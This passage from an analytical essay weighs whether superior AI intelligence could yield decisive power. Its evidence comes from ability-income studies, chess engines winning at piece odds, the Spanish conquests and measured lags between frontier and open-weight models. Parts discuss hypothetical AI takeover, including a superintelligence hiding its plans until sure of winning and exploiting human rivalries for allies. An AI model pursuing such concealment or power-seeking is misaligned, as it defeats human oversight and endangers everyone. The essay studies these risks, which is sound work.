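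Income seems to offer more direct evidence of saturation. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) studied 59,000 Swedish men and found that ability and pay were strongly related overall. But above about €60,000 a year, average ability stopped rising with pay and stayed about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income.

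Similar data from Finland and Norway do not show this plateau. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, used Finnish military tests and found that average ability rose faster near the top of the income scale. Of the top 1 percent of earners, 29 percent had the highest possible test score. Terviö could not explain why Sweden looked different. He and two other economists then examined more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the top 1 percent of earners scored about one standard deviation above median earners, and the slope of the ability-earnings relation was steepest at the top.

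The Swedish plateau would not prove saturation even if it appeared everywhere. It shows that average ability stops rising with income, but saturation means that average income stops rising with ability, and income can keep rising with ability despite the plateau. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 men, 100 are very able. Twenty of the very able and 36 of the others get well-paid jobs, and a quarter of each group then reach the very top by luck. Very able men make up 36 percent of those at the top (5 of 14) and 36 percent of those just below (15 of 42), so average ability is the same at both income levels. Yet very able men were five times as likely as the others to reach the top (5 percent against 1 percent).

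Luck can even make average skill fall at the highest levels of success. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a 2012 simulation by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, in which agents with different levels of skill went through repeated trials and each success made the next one more likely. Skill helped every agent, but the most successful agents were on average less skilled than the moderately successful ones. Agents of middling skill were so much more common that the lucky ones among them outnumbered the highly skilled.

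Terviö calculated average earnings at each level of ability and found that they rose along the whole range, a little faster near the top. He also cites a finding that about 7 percent of Finnish men with the highest score on a spatial reasoning test had filed patents, compared with less than 1 percent of those who scored below the median.

### The top 1 percent

Studies of gifted children test more directly whether ability stops mattering at some level. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) followed more than 2,300 people who had taken the SAT, an American university entrance exam, by age 13 and scored in the top 1 percent for their age. An ordinary school test could not have told these children apart, because they would all have got nearly everything right. Lubinski and Benbow think that tests with this low a ceiling, along with small samples and short follow-ups, explain why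 earlier researchers believed in a threshold beyond which more ability makes no difference.

More than 25 years later, the top quarter of this group were more likely than the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a patent, an academic or literary publication, or an income in the top 5 percent. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* draws the same conclusion from young people in the top 1 percent for mathematical reasoning. It adds that their level of ability predicts how much they achieve, and the balance between their mathematical, verbal and spatial abilities predicts the field they achieve it in.

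Lubinski and Benbow also report on two smaller groups whose mathematical or verbal scores put them in the top 1 in 10,000. Between 37 and 44 percent of them earned doctorates, compared with under 2 percent of the population, and between 9 and 15 percent held patents, compared with about 1 percent. One became a deputy assistant to an American president, and another became a vice president of a Fortune 500 company.

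These results are strong evidence against a curve that flattens within the human range, at least for achievement. They provide less evidence about power. A patent gives its owner control over one invention, and most of these extraordinarily gifted people never obtained one. The deputy assistant had an influential job, but the president, who may well have been less gifted, could have dismissed him or her at any time.

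### What a narrow range can hide

The human evidence so far shows a real but modest link between ability and success. People who think that a much larger capability gap would have a much larger effect can reasonably reply that a trait predicts less among people who barely differ in it. Height, for example, hardly predicts who can reach a high shelf among men between 1.79 and 1.81 metres tall, but it predicts this very well among people of all heights, including children.

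Statisticians have a formula for this effect, which they call restriction of range. Correlation measures how closely two quantities go together, from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for a perfect one (leaving aside negative values). Let r be the correlation between ability and power across all minds, including AI systems, and let u be the spread of ability among humans divided by the spread among all minds. The correlation among humans alone is then

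r' = ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose r is 0.9 and humans span a tenth of the full spread, so u is 0.1. The numerator is then 0.09 and the denominator is √(1 − 0.81 + 0.0081) = √0.1981, or about 0.445, which gives a correlation among humans of about 0.20. Ability could therefore be by far the most important source of power across all minds and still look minor to someone who studied only people.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the correlation between ability and income. A correlation of about 0.4 would roughly produce the Finnish and Norwegian result that the top 1 percent of earners score one standard deviation above the median earner. The last column below shows what a correlation of 0.4 among humans would imply for all minds, if income is treated as a crude stand-in for power.

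| Human spread as a share of the full spread | Correlation among humans, if it is 0.9 across all minds | Correlation across all minds, if it is 0.4 among humans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.97 |

The calculation rests on two assumptions. The first is that the effect is linear, meaning that each extra unit of ability adds the same amount of power at every level. This rules out saturation. If power stopped rising just above the ability of the best human, the correlation among people could still be 0.4, and the human data would not show the ceiling.

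The other assumption is that everything else that affects power, such as money, allies and luck, varies no more among all minds than among humans. It might vary far more. One AI may have no money, legal rights or internet access, while another runs the computers of a large bank. If these other influences were also spread ten times as widely, the correlation across all minds would be 0.20, the same as among humans.

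The correlation between ability and power also depends on which minds are sampled. Adding thousands of mice would widen the range and raise the correlation, since mice have little ability and little power, but it would provide no evidence about what happens above the human level.

Even a very high correlation does not guarantee a large effect. An IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average, so the extra earnings Grace reports for that score come to $3,000 to $9,250 a year per standard deviation. If the effect were linear, an AI 50 standard deviations above the average person, far beyond anything an IQ test could measure, would earn an extra $150,000 to $460,000 a year. That is a good salary, but it would not give the AI control of the world. If each standard deviation multiplied income by 1.1, someone starting from $50,000 would reach about $6 million, which many people already earn.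 For a mind to become dominant, ability would have to bring power in some way that wages don't reflect.

The restricted-range reply therefore shows only that the human evidence is compatible with a strong effect of ability on power. It also depends on the human range being narrow, which Grace denies, citing chess ratings. If the spread of ability among humans were half the spread among all minds, a correlation of 0.9 between ability and power across all minds would imply a correlation of 0.72 among people. The Nordic income data suggest a much weaker link.

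Her answer is strongest for particular skills. Much of the variation in chess skill comes from practice, whereas the Nordic studies measured general ability with a short test taken at around 18 or 19. To use her answer against premise 4, we would need to know how widely people differ in the skills that win power and how much power the most skilled people get, but nobody has measured either well.

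### Gaps wider than human ones

Some comparisons avoid the problem of a narrow range of ability. Grace notes that elephants are far more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them or have obviously more control over the environment. Greater ability seems to have brought elephants no dominance here, but the two species want different things and seldom compete, and elephants can't make the long-term plans that would let them use their intelligence against an insect. Humans haven't got rid of gnats either, though they have driven many larger animals to extinction, often without trying.

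Corporations are a closer comparison, because they pursue goals and do things that no individual could, such as designing an airliner. Grace argues that the usual case for expecting AI to take over would also imply that corporations will. Corporations cause serious problems, but people mostly keep them under control, perhaps partly because they consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or leave. But the East India Company, which had its own army, ruled much of India for about a century.

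### When copies supply the other inputs

Saturation depends on the other inputs staying fixed. For a human genius they mostly do, because she has one body and limited hours in the day, and everything else she needs must come from other people. By contrast, the developer of what Amodei calls "powerful AI" could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and each copy could order materials, direct people and control laboratory equipment. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) uses the same definition for the level of AI that raises concerns for civilisation as a whole.

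A million copies working at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million people, a hundred times the workforce of the Manhattan Project. The objection that a single clever mind cannot do the work of a society would no longer apply, at least to the thinking involved. Grace accepts this, and writes that AI systems whose combined ability was only slightly above von Neumann's probably couldn't take over the world, but that systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. She leaves open how much thinking AI will do in total and what share of it will go towards gaining power. If AI did only a tiny fraction of the world's thinking for several decades, people would have time to learn how to deal with it.

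The copies could also do much of the work that the research group's formula held fixed. Divide the group's other half into two parts: 0.4 for work that AI could learn to do, such as programming, negotiating and running robots, and 0.1 for things that nobody can speed up, such as waiting for cells to grow. If thinking becomes a times as fast and the work that AI can learn becomes b times as fast, then

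output = 1/(0.5/a + 0.4/b + 0.1)

When a is 1,000 and b is still 1, output is about 2, as before. Raising b to 1,000 as well increases output to about 9.9. The ceiling has risen from 2 to 10, and it would be 100 if the part that nobody can speed up were only 0.01. Output still saturates, but at a level set by the remaining input that AI can neither provide nor do without.

That last input may also shrink over time. Amodei expects other inputs to limit intelligence heavily at first, but less over time as it finds ways around them. Researchers might learn to replace an animal experiment with one in a dish, or build an instrument to collect missing data. Physical laws would still be limits. He regards the speed and order of these changes as the main question, and the answer probably differs a great deal between inputs. Copies could start writing software or trading shares the day they were switched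 on, and use the profits to hire people for whatever they couldn't do themselves, but building robots, chip factories and power stations would take years.

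## How far skill can make up for fewer resources

An AI system that needed robots or power stations would at first have to get them from people who already owned them. Whether it could do so depends partly on how far skill can make up for having fewer resources. This is usually hard to judge from history, because nobody can put a number on a general's skill. It is easier to study in chess, where ratings measure the players' skill and the stronger player can start without some of the pieces, a handicap known as giving "odds".

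### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal reported playing a series of games against Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess programs, with some of Stockfish's pieces missing. titotal is a casual player with an estimated rating of about 1,100, while Stockfish's is 3,549. In an ordinary game, the Elo formula gives titotal about one chance in 1.3 million of winning.

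| Stockfish plays without | Games reported | titotal's win rate | Rating points the handicap was worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | about 50 | 2% | 1,800 |
| Two bishops | 4 | 50% | 2,450 |
| The queen | 10 | 90% | 2,800 |

The last column shows how many rating points titotal would have had to gain to get the same result with equal pieces. The samples are tiny. Two wins in four games are compatible with a true win rate between 7 and 93 percent. titotal also tried a few games with only a knight missing and lost them all.

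titotal's method against Stockfish, which played without its queen, was to avoid blunders and swap pieces whenever possible. By the usual count (pawn 1, knight or bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9), titotal started with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, a 30 percent advantage. Swapping off all the knights and bishops made the count 27 to 18, a 50 percent advantage, and left Stockfish fewer pieces to set traps with.

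An extra rook helped much less, although it is nominally worth almost as much as two bishops. A rook starts in the corner and usually does little until late in the game, so titotal was in effect playing the opening against Stockfish with equal forces. By the time the rook came into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference in material.

titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity's fight against a superhuman AI to an amateur's game against a grandmaster, a holder of the highest chess title. The amateur can win, titotal replied, given an extra queen, and at some level of disadvantage no amount of intelligence is enough.

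### An engine that expects mistakes

Critics objected that Stockfish was a poor choice for the experiment. It selects the move that does best against the strongest replies. When it is a queen down, every move loses against those replies, so its search does little to favor a difficult trap over a simple exchange that loses slowly. titotal had similarly suspected that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish by choosing positions that an amateur finds confusing.

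Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured this problem in another engine, Leela Chess Zero, playing without its queen against a fixed opponent. Leela won 35 percent of its games when it examined 800 positions before each move, but only 25 percent when it examined 20,000. With the longer search, Leela found the correct replies to its own traps and so rejected those traps, even though the opponent might never have found the replies.

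Joshi's remedy was to make the search assume a weaker opponent. Ordinary search samples the opponent's best replies more and more often. The new version stops adjusting after a set number of visits to a position and keeps sampling replies, including bad ones, in the proportions reached by then. Leela then won 58 percent of games when it searched 800 positions and 82 percent when it searched 20,000. More computation now helped because the engine used it to exploit a fallible opponent instead of preparing for a perfect one.

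### Engines built to give odds

In April 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon played six games against the engine Komodo, which started each one without a knight. Each side had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move. As Smerdon recounts in *Knight Slays Dragon*, Komodo's rating was about 900 points higher than his, enough for an expected score above 99 percent in normal chess. He lost the first game after a blunder, then won the other five by keeping the position blocked and trading pieces, sometimes at the cost of a pawn. Doggers reports in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds* that Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster on the Komodo team, concluded that a full knight was too much to give a grandmaster in games that fast.

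Kaufman later joined volunteers who adapted Leela for handicap games on Lichess. At first they used only "contempt", a setting that makes the engine play as if its opponent were weaker. Playing without one knight, this version scored 24 wins, 5 losses and 2 draws against grandmasters rated around 2500, though the stronger grandmaster David Navara beat it 7–3 in March 2024. As Kaufman explains in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the volunteers then trained special networks on 100,000 to 500,000 games each, mostly against programs that imitate human players. They added Joshi's search in February 2025.

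| Leela plays without | Opponent | Speed | Score (Leela first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 14–2 |
| A knight | Joel Benjamin | Slow | 3.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Blitz | 44.5–14.5 |
| A rook | 17 players with an average rating of 2166 | Slow | 22–9 |
| A queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | Blitz | 14–20 |
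| A queen | Jaan Ehlvest | Blitz | 3–1 |

*Man and machine* (The Spectator Australia, 2025) reports that Nakamura was ranked second in the world when he lost 14–2 to the chess engine Leela, which started without a knight. They played blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. Nakamura expected to do better when Leela started without a rook, and was surprised to lose that match too (Kaufman, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, 2025). He did draw a match in which Leela started without its queen, played at bullet speed, which is even faster than blitz.

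Xiong's win is the best recent human result. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Grandmasters and International Masters, the next title down, played more than 400 games at the slowest speed allowed, three minutes plus one second a move. Only Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won more games than he lost, and even he had a losing score on his first day.

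Leela's queen-odds version, which plays without its queen, has improved a great deal since its launch. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put the first version at about 1800 on Lichess's scale in rapid games, which are slower than blitz. By the spring of 2025, a person needed a Lichess blitz rating of 2767 to break even when Leela moved first, according to Kaufman, in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. Some of that increase is due to the faster games. But a player like titotal, whose Lichess blitz rating was 1200, would have little hope against the queen-odds version at that speed.

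Ehlvest, once ranked fifth in the world, was 63 when he lost 3–1. In the same discussion thread, Restrepo (2025) quotes Kaufman's report that Ehlvest moved faster than he needed to and thought this was the main reason he lost.

It is reasonable to object that most of these results come from fast games. In *Queen for Knight challenge*, the chess programmer Whittington (2026) argued that blitz proves little because people make careless blunders in it, and asked for games of at least half an hour. Kaufman replied that a bot's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games.

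Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) supports that estimate. Leela's human opponents had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed on a home computer, with up to 12 games running at once. It still won 18 rook-odds games, drew 8 and lost 5. Those results correspond to a rating of 2321, about 600 points below its blitz rating of 2909 against the top grandmasters. Many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers or young adults who may have been underrated.

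Kaufman estimates that in slow games a player rated about 2400 should be level with Leela at rook odds, and one rated about 2600 at knight odds. The result in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* roughly fits, since Benjamin won two games, lost one and drew five. So thinking time restores much of the value of extra pieces, but an International Master with an extra rook and an hour and a half to think would only be about even with Leela.

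Before these matches, experts misjudged the balance between skill and material in both directions. About three-quarters of the predictions for Smerdon's 2020 match favoured Komodo, including some from grandmasters. Five years later, Leela was beating grandmasters at rook odds, which Kaufman thinks nobody imagined when the project began. Smerdon noticed that hardly anyone had predicted a close match. He suspects that people look at either the difference in skill or the missing piece, and forget to weigh one against the other. If chess experts do this with a game they know well, confident intuitions about whether intelligence would beat resources in a real conflict deserve little trust.

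### The price of a missing piece

In 2024 Kaufman estimated the rating a person would need for an even game against Magnus Carlsen, whose rating he took as 2900, if each player had ten minutes plus ten seconds a move.

| Carlsen plays without | Rating of an equal opponent | Skill gap the handicap cancels |
|---|---|---|
| A pawn | 2600 | 300 |
| A knight | 2200 | 700 |
| A rook | 2000 | 900 |
| The queen (playing Black) | 1400 | 1,500 |
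| The queen and both knights | 1000 | 1,900 |

On these figures, Carlsen without his queen would probably score at least half the points against titotal. Stockfish, rated more than 600 points above Carlsen, lost nine games out of ten. The ratings come from different pools of players and the Carlsen figures are only estimates, but the contrast suggests the way Stockfish plays contributed a lot to its defeats.

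The value of a piece also depends on the player's skill. In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman values an extra knight at about 1,000 rating points for an International Master, 600 for a player rated 1800 and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old, who will probably soon lose a piece anyway. An extra piece therefore doesn't add a fixed amount to a player's strength, because it takes skill to keep it and use it.

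*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* examines many more games, played on Lichess against a version of Leela that offers 14 handicaps, from missing two knights to missing its queen and both rooks. It groups the games by handicap, speed and the human's rating, then fits an S-shaped curve to the results to estimate the rating at which people score 50 percent. These break-even ratings are too high, perhaps by a couple of hundred points, so they make Leela look stronger than it is.

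One reason is that people choose when to stop playing. Suppose two players have the same rating, but one wins half of the games against Leela and the other wins a tenth, and each stops after a first win. On average, the first will play 2 games and the second will play 10. Together they win 2 games out of 12, or 17 percent, although their average chance of winning is 30 percent. The player who wins less often counts for more because they play more games. One user with a rating in the 1400s played more than a thousand games, which visibly distorted one of the graphs.

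People may also copy Leela's fast play and think less than they would against a person, and some resign early because the games don't affect their ratings. Too few strong players played at the smaller handicaps, so the curve had to be extrapolated beyond the results.

A near-beginner can beat a strong chess engine if the engine's handicap is big enough. Someone who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess beat the engine Leela, which was playing without its bishops and knights, after about nine attempts and with the help of general advice such as swapping pieces when ahead.

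### What chess leaves out

Without its queen, Leela still has 30 of its 39 points of material, or 77 percent of what its opponent has. Without its queen and both rooks, it has 51 percent. If people discovered an AI running on a few rented servers, it might control less than a millionth of the resources they could use against it. Chess shows that skill can overcome a moderate disadvantage, but it provides no evidence about one that large.

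Leela also depends on its opponent making mistakes. A player with an extra rook can win by playing correctly, so if the rules of chess allowed it, a beginner could copy Stockfish's moves and beat Leela at rook odds nearly every time.

Chess also lets an engine practise. By December 2025 the Leela odds bots had played more than a million games on Lichess, in addition to their training games, and they could play again after a loss. An AI that tried to seize power and failed might not get a second attempt.

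Chess also lacks secrets, new technology and betrayal, which titotal accepts would help a more intelligent opponent. But titotal points out that people could combine their armies against an AI that still depended on them for electricity. That assumes people discover the AI early. One reader replied that a superintelligence would keep its plans hidden until it was sure of winning, which a chess player cannot do.

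### Cortés and Pizarro

The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru involved secrets, allies and unfamiliar weapons. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he captured the capital of the Aztec empire, which had millions of subjects. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in the middle of a much larger army. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, argued in 2020 that these cases make an AI takeover more plausible. In his view, they show that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region quickly, even with few resources, little initial knowledge of the region, and only a modest advantage in technology and cunning.

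A common reply is that disease explains much of the Spanish success. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in the summer of 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox then struck the city and killed the new emperor before Cortés returned to besiege it. In Peru, an epidemic may have killed Atahualpa's father, whose sons then fought a civil war that was just ending when Pizarro arrived.

Local allies mattered at least as much. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought beside Cortés in the siege, so comparing 500 soldiers with an empire greatly overstates the odds against him at the end. The Spaniards also had horses, steel swords and armour, which their opponents lacked. None of these explanations requires the Spaniards to have been more intelligent than the Aztecs or the Incas, and there is no reason to think they were.

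But gaining allies depends partly on skill. Working through interpreters, Cortés had to find out who hated the Aztecs and persuade them to join him. So the conquests are better evidence that a small group can gain power by exploiting other people's quarrels than that intelligence can replace an army. An AI might do the same if it could offer one side something valuable, but it could not count on a plague or a civil war.

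The conquests are also famous because they succeeded. In 1528 another Spaniard, Pánfilo de Narváez, marched into Florida with about 300 men and many of the same advantages in weapons, and four of the men survived.

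## How quickly rivals catch up

A technological advantage helps much less against people who have time to acquire the same technology. Cortés took the Aztec capital in two years, too little time for the Aztecs to learn to breed horses or make steel. The Mapuche of southern Chile had more time. They captured horses from the Spaniards, became skilled riders within a few decades and kept most of their land independent for about three centuries.

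Premise 5 is that a lead in AI will last long enough for the leader to use it. Whether it does depends on the lag, the time a follower needs to reach a level the leader has already reached. The best open-weight models usually trail the best closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, by months. How much a lag of a few months matters depends on what the leader can do in that time.

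### How a capability spreads

Rivals can learn a lot from published research. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small team of academics nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, although they had little public information to work from. But leading companies also read published research, so they benefit when a smaller rival such as the Chinese company DeepSeek publishes a more efficient method.

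Knowledge also moves when people change jobs. A researcher who leaves a company remembers what worked there and, just as usefully, what failed. Some researchers have moved from OpenAI to smaller companies such as France's Mistral, but others have moved the other way, and the leading companies can pay more. According to Epoch AI, a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, about twice as much as at DeepSeek after adjusting for price differences.

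Sometimes a rival only needs to know that something is possible in order to catch up. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI published little about how it had trained the model, yet DeepSeek released a similar one, R1, in January 2025. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners managed once somebody had shown it could be done.

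DeepSeek let anyone download R1. An open-weight release immediately removes the lag for everyone with the computers to run the model, and the developer can't take it back. But companies choose whether to release their models this way, and they change their minds. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote an essay in favour of open models, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next models closed, at least at first. The Chinese company Baidu switched from closed to open models after R1 came out.

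A follower can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. This takes surprisingly little data. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) can be enough to distil R1, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Some skills transfer better than others. A distilled model about a fifth of R1's size scored 93 percent on a set of mathematics problems where R1 scored 97, but on harder competition problems it scored 56 percent to R1's 80.

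Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of distilling Claude. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. A company can distil only a model it can use, so a leader can stop rivals from distilling its best model by keeping that model to itself, though it then gives up the income from selling access.

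Theft could be faster than any of these. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, and the bomb was a close copy of an American design that Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed on. The Soviets still had to produce the plutonium, whereas someone who steals a model's parameters needs only chips to run it on. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that if an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers arrives soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe for training it, and maybe the parameters as well.

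### What the capabilities index measures

Measuring a lag requires a scale that can compare models released years apart. A single benchmark, or standard test, doesn't work for long, because models soon get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. Because many models have scores on several of the same tests, the index can estimate the difficulty of each test and the capability of each model together, and so compare even two models that have no test in common.

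Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. If C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope, then

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. This is the Elo formula with a benchmark in place of the opponent, except that each benchmark has its own slope. As with Elo ratings, only differences matter, so Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150.

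If one model is 4 points below a benchmark's difficulty and another is 4 points above it, they should score 42 and 58 percent when the benchmark's slope is 0.08. When the slope is 0.21, they should score 30 and 70 percent. Both slopes come from real benchmarks, so the same 8-point gap can look modest on one test and large on another.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and acknowledged that no single number can fully capture what a model can do. Claude models did better than the method predicted on a coding test, and several did worse than predicted on a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better on the images. The scores also change as new results come in. OpenAI's o3's score was 144 in the data Epoch AI published with its October 2025 estimate of the lag and 147 in the data it published in May 2026, although the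 model had not changed.

### Measured lags

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by an average of three months since January 2023, or about 7 points on the index. In May 2026, it put the average for that year at four months, or 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and measured the lag back to the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the resamples. This threshold is lenient, so noisier scores would make the lag look shorter. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose to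 six months.

Other tests have mostly found longer lags. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026. It found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and the model's skill at hacking and other cyber tasks similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on 70 short cyber tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so open-weight models seemed to be catching up. But the models GLM-5.2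 matched all came out before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps AISI has seen. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model trailed by 6 to 7 months on a cyber version of the index. The two organisations use different tests, so the gap may not really have widened.

| Measured by | Date | Skills tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
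| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Averages can also hide sudden changes. In May 2026 Amodei said that China was 6 to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on important benchmarks. Amodei may still have been right, because those benchmarks don't necessarily test dangerous cyber skills.

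In the first half of 2026, open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks, whose questions are not published, but 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. This is most likely because their developers train harder for the public tests. Some of the difference may be artificial, because testers often run open-weight models on other companies' computers, where small setup faults can lower the scores.

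The most important bias in all these comparisons is that they leave out models the leaders have built but not released. Suppose a leading company uses its best model internally for three months before selling access, while its follower releases each model as soon as it is ready. If the follower releases a matching model six months after the leader does, it is nine months behind. Internal models also matter most for premise 5, because a company trying to use its lead would have little reason to sell access to its best model.

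If the leader's nearest rival is another closed developer, the lead should be measured against that rival rather than against open-weight models. Ho and colleagues found in late 2025 that the ten best models, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of one another on their original scale. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so that gap amounts to between four and five months of progress. A company that hoped to dominate would have to stay ahead of these rivals as well as the public.

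### What holds followers back

Most followers have far fewer chips than the leaders. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the maker of the GLM models) combined. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

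If the leader's computing power grows fourfold every year, a company with a tenth as much has what the leader had 20 months ago. With no other help, its models would also be 20 months behind. The measured lags are only 3 to 10 months, so copying, distillation and clever engineering presumably make up a good part of the difference.

Rivals are unlikely to make up all of a large disadvantage in computing power. Epoch AI thinks that distillation might let a company match the leader's general ability with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. If distillation cut the computing power needed to a quarter, a tenfold disadvantage would still be 2.5 to 1. AI companies spend most of their computing power on experiments, and a follower that copies a method still has to find out which details matter. Then it has to train a model, which might take three months even if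 it knew exactly what to do on the day the leader's model came out.

Epoch AI guesses that the overall difference in computing power has not changed much, which would explain why the lag has stayed fairly steady. It doubts that China's lag behind the United States will shrink much in the next two or three years, because American companies are building enormous data centres while export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Smuggled or rented chips could offset some of China's disadvantage.

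### Why a steady lag can hide a growing gap

The gap in capability and the lag in time are related by

gap = lag × pace

where the pace is the number of points the leader gains per year, averaged over the last lag. Epoch AI's 8 points and four months seem to imply a pace of 24 points a year. But the four months come from the generous rule, which treats a model as level when it is merely too close to call, whereas the 8 points are the full difference in scores. The six-month lag is the right one to use here, and it gives a pace of 16 points a year. That is also close to the pace from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, which was 20 points in a little under 14 months.

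Now suppose the leader speeds up tenfold, to 160 points a year, and the follower stays six months behind. The gap grows from 8 points to 20 after one month, 44 after three and 80 after six, where it stays. Someone who measured only the lag would miss this change, which would leave the follower four times as far behind as Claude 3.5 Sonnet was behind GPT-5. An 80-point gap is also larger than the distance in Epoch AI's data from Baichuan-7B, a small Chinese model released in 2023, to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, which is about 70 points.

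An 80-point gap is hard to interpret in practical terms because the size of a point depends on the shape of the formula and on existing benchmarks, none of which test abilities so far beyond today's. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that a few months of very fast progress could separate two AI systems by more than several years of ordinary progress.

There is some evidence that the pace has already changed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for danger, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying progress inside Anthropic, using Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR found that Anthropic's models had gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since, which is 1.9 times as fast (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If points on the two indexes are comparable, a rival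 that stayed six months behind would now trail by about 14 points instead of 8.

The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. This could mean that Anthropic's rivals have sped up less, in which case the gap between them may already be growing. But it could also be that the index measures some companies' models better than others.

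METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the change, and guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Readers can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The redactions are a small example of a leader keeping knowledge from spreading to its rivals.

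### Decisive strategic advantage

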